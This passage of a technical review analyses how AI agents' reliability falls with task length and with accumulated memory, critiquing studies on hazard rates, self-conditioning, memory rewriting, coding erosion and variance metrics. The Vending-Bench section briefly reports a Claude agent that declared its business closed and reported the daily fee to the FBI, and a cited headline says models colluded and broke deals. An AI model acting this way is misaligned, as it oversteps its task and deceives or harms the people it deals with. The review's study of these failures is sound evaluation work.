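| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% | 74.5% |
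| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 96.0% | 78.8% | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 59.6% | 44.4% | 51.5% | 42.6% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 52.5% | 62.6% | 55.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% | 33.0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
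| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 9.1% | 2.0% | 8.1% | 0.4% |
| Mean | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% | |

All ten models did worse on the longest tasks than on the shortest, but six of them did better on the longest group than on the second-longest. An agent's success shouldn't rise as a single task gets longer, but the four groups contain different tasks, which differ in more than length.

On the partial-credit score, software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, web research from 0.80 to 0.63, and document processing only from 0.74 to 0.71. The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length may need 15 to 25. If each call has a 2% chance of failure, six calls all succeed 89% of the time and twenty calls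 67%, so the number of calls could explain a good part of the difference between these domains.

The collapse in software engineering also occurs mainly in the weaker models. On software engineering tasks longer than half an hour, the top four models in the table had a mean pass rate of 78%, while the other six averaged 20% (our arithmetic). One of those six, Mistral 24B, still had a pass rate of 70%.

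A time horizon has little meaning when success hardly depends on how long tasks take humans. For this reason, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes from its main analysis any benchmark where that relationship is too weak.

The experimental limits may also have made the curves steeper. Khanal and colleagues stopped a run when it reached a cap on steps, used 120,000 input tokens, or repeated the same tool call three times within six steps. Long tasks are more likely to hit such limits, and some of the stopped runs might have succeeded with higher ones.

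### Is the decay faster than geometric?

Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than geometric decay would predict. They treat a long task as four short ones, so Qwen3 30B's 75.8% pass rate on short tasks predicts a rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, on long ones. Its actual rate was 22%. They treat a medium task as two short ones, which predicts a 29% pass rate for Mistral Nemo, but it passed only 12%.

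Those are the study's two examples. The table's fourth-power column applies the rule to all ten models, and eight of them do *better* on long tasks than the geometric rule predicts. GLM-4.5 Air and Qwen3 30B do worse, though GLM's shortfall and some of the other models' gains are within the margin of error. Eight models also beat the prediction in a second table in the study, which has slightly different pass rates, but the exceptions there are Qwen3 30B and Qwen3 32B. The claim holds up better on medium tasks, where six of the ten models fall below the squared rate, although GLM does so by only a fraction of a point.

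The rule is unreliable, partly because an exponent of four understates the difference in task length. Long tasks take humans 30 to 120 minutes, while short ones take at most 5. If a typical short task takes three minutes and a typical long one an hour, the exponent should be 20, and DeepSeek V3 should succeed on 23% of long tasks instead of 85%. The rule also has a bias in the other direction, because raising an average to the fourth power gives too low a prediction when tasks differ in difficulty, for the same reason that pass^k exceeds the pass rate to the power k. The eight models that beat the rule are therefore no evidence of a falling hazard, but the study doesn't show decay faster than geometric either.

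Khanal and colleagues attribute their supposed result to clustered errors. They argue that a confused agent stays confused, so its failures are positively correlated across steps, and that this makes long tasks fail more often. But if each step's error rate is fixed, the correlation makes long tasks fail less often. If two steps each fail 10% of the time, a task that needs both succeeds 81% of the time when the failures are independent and 90% of the time when they always occur together.

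| How the two steps fail | Chance that neither fails |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% |
| Always together | 90% |
| Second step fails 20% of the time after a success | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% |

When failures coincide, they are concentrated in the same runs, so more of the other runs have no errors. The derivation in the study's appendix starts from the correct premise that correlation increases the variance in the number of failed steps. But if the average number of failures stays the same, more variance generally means more runs with many errors and more with none.

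The bottom row is different because the error rate of the second step has gone up. This is a rising hazard, and it does lower the chance of a clean run. To show a rising hazard, researchers need to check whether the next step becomes riskier in runs that have gone well so far. Khanal and colleagues instead point to runs that end before the agent completes even the first subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of such runs rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. A failure at the beginning can't come from errors that built up over a long run, so it is more likely that the long tasks were harder from the start.

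### Sixteen steps along a hidden chain

Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (September 2026) sets task length directly, from 2 to 32 steps. Three of its four task families give the model a series of operations: updating account balances, following a variable through reassignments, or editing a short string. In the fourth, the agent calls a tool to inspect a node, learns where the next one is, and repeats this for the required number of hops. A program checks every answer. Nine models produced 10,664 trajectories.

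For each of the 36 combinations of model and task, Mittal compared a geometric curve with a straight line and with a threshold, where success holds up and then drops. The geometric curve fitted best in 28. This is decent support for geometric decay as a rough description, but Mittal left out the obvious alternatives, curves with a rising or falling hazard. With at most five task lengths per combination, those would have been hard to tell apart anyway.

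The striking result comes from the chain of tool calls.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Seven of the nine models were perfect at two steps, and none exceeded 33% at sixteen. Success fell faster than geometric decay would predict. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time over eight steps, which implies about 75% over sixteen, but it managed only 13%. The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each model apparently had only 15 runs at each length. Such a small sample would explain why Qwen2.5-7B improved between four and sixteen steps, but not why Qwen2.5-72B fell from 13 successes to 2. Either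 something made the later steps riskier, or a limit in the set-up cut the runs short. Mittal reports that 21% of trajectories contained a turn the program couldn't read as a valid action, and that this became more common with length.

The models are also old. The three commercial ones, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are small, cheap models from 2024 and 2025, so the table can't be used to predict how far a leading model of late 2026 would get.

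Mittal also reports a rising hazard, based on a fall in step accuracy from 58% in the first third of long trajectories to 44% in the last third. Step accuracy doesn't measure the hazard, which counts only runs that haven't yet failed. In the same study, agents rarely recovered from an error, so accuracy would fall even if the hazard were constant. Over 30 steps with a constant 5% hazard and no recovery, average accuracy would be 76% in the first ten steps and 27% in the last ten.

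Mittal takes a mean per-step reliability of r = 0.61 and projects success rates of 42% at 8 steps, 36% at 15, 33% at 20, 30% at 30 and 24% at 100. These rates are much higher than the powers of 0.61, since 0.61⁸ is 2% and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is effectively zero. The study doesn't explain the difference, but Mittal most likely calculated $r^H$ separately for each combination of model and task and then averaged the results. Suppose 30% of the combinations have a reliability of 0.998, 18% have 0.94, and the rest have 0.272. The mean is 0.61, and averaging the powers gives 40%, 36%, 34%, 31% and 25% (our arithmetic), all within two percentage points of the published figures.

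If so, the projections are another case of mixed difficulty, combining pairings of model and task that almost never fail with others that almost never succeed. An agent with a per-step reliability of 0.61 would complete far fewer than 24% of hundred-step jobs.

### Do errors lead to more errors?

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which every step is easy. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers supply the knowledge and the plan, so the model only has to carry out the plan. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, the chance of a run without errors fell below 50% within 15 turns.

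The accuracy of single turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, smaller models were less accurate than at the start, an effect of the long context. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues use the term *self-conditioning* for a model becoming more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. This may happen because training rewards the model for continuing a text in the same way.

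Over 100 turns, very large models were largely unaffected by context length, but they still suffered from self-conditioning, in which a model's past errors make further errors more likely. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering avoided self-conditioning and much of the limit on task length. When Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words at once and asked for the total, GPT-5 with reasoning handled 2,176 additions at 80% accuracy or better, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning handled no more than six.

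Self-conditioning can't explain faster-than-geometric decay on tasks that a single error ruins. Until the first error, the context contains none of the model's own errors, so the chance of a faultless run depends only on how accuracy changes as an error-free history grows, which is the long-context effect. Self-conditioning matters for tasks in which an agent could still repair a mistake, because it makes further mistakes more likely when the agent needs to recover.

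Evidence from realistic tasks is thinner. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, typically an agent repeating an action that hadn't worked. They admit that such judgements are subjective, and they had no successful runs for comparison. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of work on long agent runs, rates the evidence that errors make later errors more likely as "moderate", and gives the same rating to the claim that length alone does not explain reliability.

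*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured hazards step by step in a 400-step ledger task. At each step the model, Qwen3-8B without reasoning, had to process a record, recognise whether it had seen the record's code before, and add one to a counter. A single hazard for the whole task would have hidden the differences between these operations. The hazard for recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, while errors in processing the current record stayed fairly steady and the model made no counter errors in 8,000 steps.

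Even here the task changed with length. Repeats after 150 or 300 steps could occur only late in a run. For codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so it got no worse at recognizing them. But it reported new codes as old ones more often as the number of codes to remember grew, in 1 of 3,860 cases in the first half and 39 of 3,740 in the second.

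### Would a shorter context help?

The experiments disagree about whether cutting the history helps, as it should if long histories and past errors both do harm. When Sinha and colleagues let the model see only its most recent turns, it kept going for longer. Mittal tried something similar on the three families without tool calls, keeping a carried-over state and a window of recent history, and success fell faster. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 50%, compared with about 36% with the full history (our arithmetic from the published slopes). Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decay, not the length of the context.

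That conclusion goes too far, because the shorter context also held less information. The running-total task requires only the last total and the dictionary, so dropping earlier context removes old mistakes without removing anything the model needs. An agent may need the reasoning behind its current state, and once that reasoning has dropped out of its window, it can no longer check whether the state is right.

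When Serval added 10 to the counter in the model's own history, the model went on counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. An exact reminder of the true count before each message corrected the count within two steps, again in all 20. The reminder came from a program that tracked the correct count. A scaffold could do the same for a simple counter, but not for a conclusion that only the model has worked out.

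## Does an agent get worse the longer it stays in use?

Unless someone changes the model or its surroundings, earlier jobs can affect an agent's performance on later ones only through what it keeps, such as notes or edited files. This material can help or harm the agent as it builds up. Plotting success on the n-th job against n measures this effect.

### A fresh copy as the control

A falling curve doesn't prove that an agent has aged, because the later jobs may simply be harder. The control is a fresh copy of the agent, with the same model and scaffold but none of the accumulated material, which attempts the same n-th job:

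$$\text{effect of use at job } n = S_{\text{used}}(n) - S_{\text{fresh}}(n)$$

Suppose a shop's agent succeeded on 90% of its early requests and now, around request 500, succeeds on 70%. The fall could mean three different things (the numbers are invented):

| Fresh copy's success around request 500 | Effect of use | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −20 points | The agent has aged |
| 70% | 0 | The requests have got harder |
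| 55% | +15 points | The memory helps, although the curve falls |

Some jobs require information that a fresh copy of the agent doesn't have. If a customer writes "same address as last time", a fresh copy fails because it has no record of the address, which makes the used agent look better than it is. A fairer control for such jobs is a fresh copy given a correct record of the facts it needs.

### Lessons that agents rewrite

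Many scaffolds have the model write a short lesson after each job and read its lessons before later jobs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured the effect of continuously updating these lessons. One of their tests uses ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A coding agent with full control over its memory worked through 400 steps and was compared with the same model starting fresh, without memory.

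| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then got worse. Zhang and colleagues write that each fell to its no-memory level or below, but Claude finished 8 points above its no-memory level. With 50 test puzzles, we calculate that each score has a standard error of about 6 or 7 points. Treating the highest of several noisy scores as the peak also exaggerates the drop that follows.

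An experiment repeated over ten runs gives firmer evidence. On 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of turning solutions into lessons, and 38.5% after ten passes. The lessons came from correct solutions, so mistakes in those solutions can't explain the fall.

To find the cause, the researchers restricted what the model could do when it updated its memory.

| How the agent updates its memory | Accuracy |
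|---|---|
| Rewrites old lessons | 43.2% |
| Adds lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but never rewrites them | 64.0% |
| Adds lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keeps the raw records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues rank rewriting as the most damaging step. But banning rewrites alone gained only 6.8 points, and also hiding the old lessons gained another 20. New lessons built on flawed old ones may therefore do more harm than rewriting. A single bad entry can also do harm. In an online shopping test, one stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of buying, and the agent's pass rate rose when the researchers removed that entry.

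### Errors that come back

Keeping raw records of past runs avoids bad summaries, but the records can contain mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) compares agents that store their own past runs with otherwise identical agents whose memory holds only correct ones. In tests on AgentDriver, an agent that plans a car's path, the two versions performed differently from the start. When the researchers put errors into the initial memory, performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs. The comparison isolates the effect of stored errors, but it doesn't measure the effect of having a memory at all.

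Deleting the faulty record may not be enough. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe *error reproduction*, a cycle in which a model draws a wrong rule from one run, follows it in the next, and then derives the same rule again from the new run. Their alternative stores runs and outcomes but no rules, and works out new guidance for each task. It had a higher overall success rate on new tasks than the other memory designs they tested.

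In a long conversation, an agent can also copy its own earlier mistakes, which is the self-conditioning described above. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tests how well a model's accuracy on a problem predicts its accuracy on the same problem after wrong answers in earlier turns. After two turns with wrong answers, the rank correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, which did little better on problems it normally solved than on the rest.

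### Facts lost over fifty sessions

An agent that summarises old conversations has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will be asked. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) generated artificial histories of 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens each, and ran real models on them with ten memory systems. They asked each agent the same set of questions at ten points between sessions 8 and 50, so the later questions were no harder in themselves. Some of their results follow.

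| Memory and model | Facts missing from memory at the end | Accuracy lost on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the full history, GPT-4o mini | 0% | 37 points | 57% |
| Running summary, GPT-4o mini | 88% | 15 points | 56% |
| Running summary, GPT-6 Luna | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Notes the model manages, GPT-4o mini | 76% | 17 points | 50% |
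| Notes the model manages, GPT-6 Luna | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Notes the model manages, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1% | 3 points | 4% |

When an agent searches its memory, every fact stays in storage, but similar facts accumulate and crowd out the right one. With GPT-4o mini, the agent rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else, so a user would have no warning that the answer was wrong. Summaries lose the facts themselves, though some of that loss isn't ageing, because a fact may never have been in the summary.

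The last row shows very little ageing of any kind, which suggests that a capable model with suitable notes can avoid most of it, at least over 50 sessions. These results come from direct questions, which are easier than tasks that depend on a remembered fact, such as writing an email to "my gym". On those tasks, accuracy was lower from the earliest sessions.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model could answer when given the relevant passages from the original history. They used this control, the fairer one described above, instead of a memoryless copy, which couldn't have known the answers.

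### Code built on earlier code

A coding agent's past work is a kind of memory, because each new feature has to fit the existing code. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 98 development goals, or milestones, from the histories of seven open-source projects. Agents worked through each project's milestones in sequence on a codebase that kept all their changes. As a control, agents also attempted each milestone separately, starting from a correct codebase.

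The score is the harmonic mean of *recall*, the share of required new tests that pass, and *precision*, the share of changed test results that are improvements. Suppose a milestone requires 20 new passes, and the agent achieves 18 but breaks 45 tests that should still pass. Recall is 90%, precision is about 30% and the score is about 45% (our arithmetic, with the study's small smoothing term).

Agents scored over 80% when they did each milestone separately, but when they did the milestones in sequence, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached only 38%. On the scikit-learn project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% on separate milestones to 21.1% in sequence. Both tests used the same milestones, so harder milestones can't explain the drop. The agents kept adding features that worked, but old functions broke faster than the agents repaired them.

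*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents write a program from scratch and extend it several times. Each extension starts a new conversation, and only the code carries over. Across 36 problems and 15 models, the pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last. The study had no control in which agents extended clean code, so the fall may partly reflect harder tasks at later stages. One program, for example, begins with simple text search and later has to recognise the structure of code in several languages. On the hidden tests of general functionality, the pass rate fell only from 62.7% to 57.7%.

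The study has better evidence that the code itself gets worse. Its *erosion* measure weights each function by its complexity (roughly the number of paths through it) times the square root of its length. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with complexity above 10. For example, if a program has one 100-line function with complexity 20 (weight 200) and ten nine-line functions with complexity 3 (total weight 90), its erosion is 200/290, or 69%. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' trajectories and in 53% of the human projects that Orlanski and colleagues examined. Agents told to avoid bloated code started with cleaner code, but erosion usually still rose.

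The two studies cover three of the four combinations needed to separate the effect of old code from that of a long working history:

| | Correct code | Agent's own earlier code |
|---|---|---|
| New working history | Deng and colleagues, control | Orlanski and colleagues |
| Continuing working history | Neither study | Deng and colleagues, main test |

Because the tasks and scores differ between the studies, even the three filled cells can't be compared directly.

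### A vending machine run for months

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), published by the company Andon Labs in February 2025, tested whether agents could stay on course for months of simulated time. Each agent started with $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. It had to order goods by email, restock the machine and set prices. It could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens, but it could keep notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

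| | Mean final worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) |

Averaged over its runs, every model stopped selling before the run ended. The collapse often began with a small mistake, such as treating an order as delivered on the morning it was due. Restocking then failed because the goods hadn't arrived, and the agent strayed from its task instead of waiting a few hours. In one Claude run that lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. An o3-mini agent spent about 1,300 messages describing tool calls in text without making any. Some agents recovered, including a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent that resumed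 sales after hundreds of idle messages.

A run that fails after 18 days looks more like an early accident than the result of gradual wear. Backlund and Petersson did not include a control in which a new copy of the agent takes over the business partway through, for example on day 100, with the same stock and accounts.

Those models are now old. The successor benchmark lasts a simulated year, adds adversarial suppliers and averages five runs per model, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a chart from a talk at AI Engineer (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 finished the year with the highest balance, ahead of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. In a version where agents compete, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

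An agent can get worse with use and still finish the year with a high balance, because the balance adds up the whole year's earnings. An agent that earns $50 a day for 200 days and $20 a day for the next 165 makes $13,300, and its balance rises every day. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, also examines performance over time, because it is hard to tell from final outcomes why agents succeed or fail. In a conference talk, *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) describes turning the operating histories of real cafés and shops into repeatable tests. Researchers could use such tests to give a used agent and a fresh one the same day's work.

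### "Agent drift" in a simulation

The most dramatic numbers on long-term decline come from a simulation, not from working agents. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports a success rate of 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones across 847 simulated workflows. Both numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, and they compare drifting systems with stable simulated ones, not with fresh copies given the same jobs. The paper also proposes an *Agent Stability Index* that combines twelve quantities, including the similarity of answers, the order of tool calls and the rate of human intervention. Each component runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability, and the first 20 interactions serve as the baseline.

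The index also has problems as a measure of ageing. It is bound to fall even if an agent changes its methods for the better. Rath's finding that drifting systems need more human intervention is partly circular, since the index already includes human intervention. One of Rath's remedies, regularly summarising past interactions, cut drift by about half in the simulation, but Zhang and colleagues found that repeatedly updating summarised lessons did harm in real models.

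### Agents that improve with use

Experience can also make agents better. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 54% of tasks without memory and 90% with raw records of earlier runs. The same kind of memory made little difference to Claude Haiku 4.5 on AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, where its success rate went from 68% to 66%.

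*ScienceClaw* (2026) describes scientific agents that revise their own programs over several rounds, and compares them with a frozen copy. On data unlike what it had learned from, the revised agent scored 16.45% higher than the frozen one on average, in relative terms, and it beat all the other methods in each of 23 disciplines. The system keeps a change only if it works again on the original task and improves results on separate validation tasks. This safeguard probably protects against much of the damage that unchecked lessons can do, but it requires tasks with answers the system can check. One of the methods without it, which revised only the agent's skills, scored below the frozen agent in 3 of 46 comparisons.

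### Is longer context the cause?

If longer context were the only cause of decline, success would depend on how many tokens the model reads, not how many jobs it has done. A correct history, a faulty one and meaningless padding would do equal harm if they were the same length. The decline would level off once the context reached a fixed limit, and clearing the context would restore the agent's performance immediately. Clearing it would not fix a decline caused by a false lesson in a file or a bug in the code.

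Longer input can reduce accuracy even when the extra text is only whitespace, according to a 2025 study by Du and colleagues that Serval cites. Backlund and Petersson argue that length can't fully explain the failures on *Vending-Bench*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling on average 51 days after its context filled up. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.17 between the day the context filled up and the day sales stopped.

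That correlation is weak evidence because leaving out one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises it to 0.81 (our arithmetic). Even the higher figure doesn't show that full contexts cause failure, because a model that uses few messages per simulated day will both fill its context and fail on later days, whether or not the two are connected.

Experiments that control what is in the context are more informative. The running-total test by Sinha and colleagues, described earlier, measured the harm from past errors separately from the harm from length. When Zhang and colleagues padded the prompt to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy changed by less than 4 points, so length explains little of the decline they found with rewritten lessons. The question is still open for coding agents. The agents in *SlopCodeBench* start a new conversation at every stage, but they have more code to read each time.

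## Does a longer task make an agent's results more variable?

Longer tasks usually lower an agent's pass rate. They could also make its results more variable, so that two runs of the same long task disagree more often than two runs of a short one. Researchers have tried to measure this with variance, but when every run either passes or fails, the most obvious variance can be calculated from the pass rate alone.

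### The variance of a pass or a fail

Score each success as 1 and each failure as 0. If $p_i$ is the agent's chance of success on task $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average over all tasks, then

$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total variance}} = \underbrace{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{within-task}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } p_i}_{\text{between-task}}$$

The three agents from earlier that all have a 60% pass rate show how this works.

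| Agent | Within-task | Between-task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60% of tasks | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Mixed | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 60% chance on every task | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |

The pass rate alone determines the total variance, so only the split between its two parts adds information, and measuring that split requires repeated runs.

The total variance is largest at a pass rate of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. It therefore tends to rise and then fall as tasks get longer and success becomes rarer. For an agent with a constant 1% chance of failing at each step, the variance is 0.09 on tasks of 10 steps, where it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0.25 at its half-life of 69 steps. At 300 steps, where it succeeds 5% of the time, the variance is back down to 0.05. The agent's results are hardest to predict at its half-life and easy to predict on very long tasks, which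 it nearly always fails.

### The variance amplification factor

Khanal and colleagues' variance amplification factor is the variance of pass rates across long tasks divided by the variance across short ones. For the published figures, however, they pooled all tasks over 30 minutes and compared them with all tasks of 30 minutes or less.

| Model | Pass rate, up to 30 min | Pass rate, over 30 min | Published factor | Factor from pass rates alone (our arithmetic) |
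|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.49 | 2.24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.48 | 2.82 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral 24B | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
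| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The four strongest models had a factor of 2.37 or more and the other six had 1.26 or less, although Khanal and colleagues had expected a factor well above 1 for every model. They concluded that a high factor is a "capability signature" and not a sign of instability, because weak models fail so many long tasks that little variance remains. They advise choosing models with both a high pass rate on long tasks and a high factor.

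The last column of the table tests this reading by dividing $p(1-p)$ for the longer tasks by $p(1-p)$ for the shorter ones, without using the repeated runs. All ten results fall inside the study's 95% confidence intervals, so the factor adds little or no information beyond the two pass rates. A value above 1 means, in effect, that the pass rate is closer to 50% on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

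An agent that falls from 99% to 95% gets a factor of 4.8, while an agent that stays at 99% gets 1, the same as one that stays at 50%. A high factor is therefore an odd reason to choose a model. Khanal and colleagues also report that the confidence intervals of strong and weak models don't overlap, but Qwen3 32B's interval, which extends to 1.54, overlaps those of DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, which start at 1.44, 1.46 and 1.53.

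A bigger problem is that Khanal and colleagues discuss the factor as a measure of run-to-run variability. DeepSeek V3 would pass 83% of its longer runs whether it had an 83% chance on every task or always solved 83% of the tasks and never solved the rest. By the written definition, more run-to-run variation can even lower the factor. Suppose an agent always solves the same half of the short tasks and never solves the rest, but has a 50% chance on every long task. Its results vary more from run to run on the long tasks, but its chance of success is the same on each of them, so the factor is 0. With three runs per task, luck would make the observed pass rates differ and raise the factor to about a third.

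### Consistent outcomes

Measuring run-to-run variation requires comparing runs of the same task. Rabanser and colleagues do this with their *outcome consistency* score:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \text{average over tasks of } (2\hat p_i - 1)^2$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the share of runs of task $i$ that succeeded. Since $(2p-1)^2 = 1 - 4p(1-p)$, the score equals 1 minus four times the within-task variance. Among the three agents with a 60% pass rate, the one that always solves the same tasks scores 1, the mixed agent 0.52, and the one with a 60% chance on every task 0.04.

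The score is too high on average when each task has only a few runs. With K runs, the excess is $4p(1-p)/K$. An agent that passes a task half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly. Two or three successes give 0.04, one or four give 0.36, and none or five give 1. The average, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 0.2. With three runs it would be 0.33, so scores from studies with different numbers of runs aren't comparable. Multiplying $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ by K/(K−1) before subtracting removes the bias, although some individual tasks then get a negative score.

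An agent that never pays a refund also gets a perfect consistency score, because Rabanser and colleagues want to keep reliability separate from accuracy. The two can't be fully separated, though. Within-task variance can't exceed total variance, so consistency must approach 1 as the pass rate approaches 100%. An agent with a 95% pass rate must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.81, while one with a 60% pass rate can score anywhere from 0.04 to 1 (our arithmetic).

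Pan and colleagues ask more narrowly that a reasoning system not contradict itself across repeated runs when it claims to be certain. An agent that gives different answers but says each time that it is unsure would meet this condition.

### Consistent steps and costs

An agent can reach the same result by a different route each time. Rabanser and colleagues count this as a loss of reliability because it complicates audits and changes how the agent can fail. They compare every pair of runs of a task on two measures and average the results.

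*Action-type consistency* compares the share of each type of action in two runs. It is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence (with base-2 logarithms), which is 0 when the runs have the same mix of action types and 1 when they have none in common. *Action-order consistency* is 1 minus the normalized edit distance, which is the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence.

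Suppose the refund agent's usual run is: verify the customer, read the policy, pay the refund, send a confirmation. Two other runs compare with it as follows (our arithmetic):

| Other run | Action types | Action order |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the policy before verifying the customer | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Never reads the policy | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Under the order score, the harmless swap counts as a bigger difference than the missing policy check, although the missing check matters more to an auditor. The action-type score ranks them correctly here, but it can't distinguish a refund of 50 from one of 500. Longer tasks probably make both scores harder to interpret, because there are more good ways to arrange the work.

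*Resource consistency* covers costs, running times and numbers of calls. For each, the researchers divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They then average these ratios and calculate the score as $e^{-x}$, where $x$ is the average. If the standard deviation is 20% of the mean for an agent's cost and 40% for its running time, the average is 0.3 and the score is 0.74.

The combined consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, steps and resources. An agent with random outcomes could therefore score about two-thirds if its steps and resource use never changed. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving steps out of the score for open-ended creative work, where a varied approach may be welcome.

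### Splitting the variance on GAIA

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* provides enough data to show how much repeated runs of the same task vary as tasks get longer. The researchers ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each of 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that reason and use tools. Level 1 questions take up to five steps, level 2 questions take five to ten, and level 3 questions have no limit. We calculated within-task variance and outcome consistency from the published figures.

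| Model and level | Pass rate | Between-task variance | Within-task variance | Intraclass correlation | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, level 1 | 62.3% | 0.185 | 0.054 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5, level 2 | 54.2% | 0.187 | 0.064 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5, level 3 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, level 1 | 22.7% | 0.100 | 0.078 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, level 2 | 23.2% | 0.119 | 0.061 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
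| GPT-4o, level 3 | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.30 | 0.83 |

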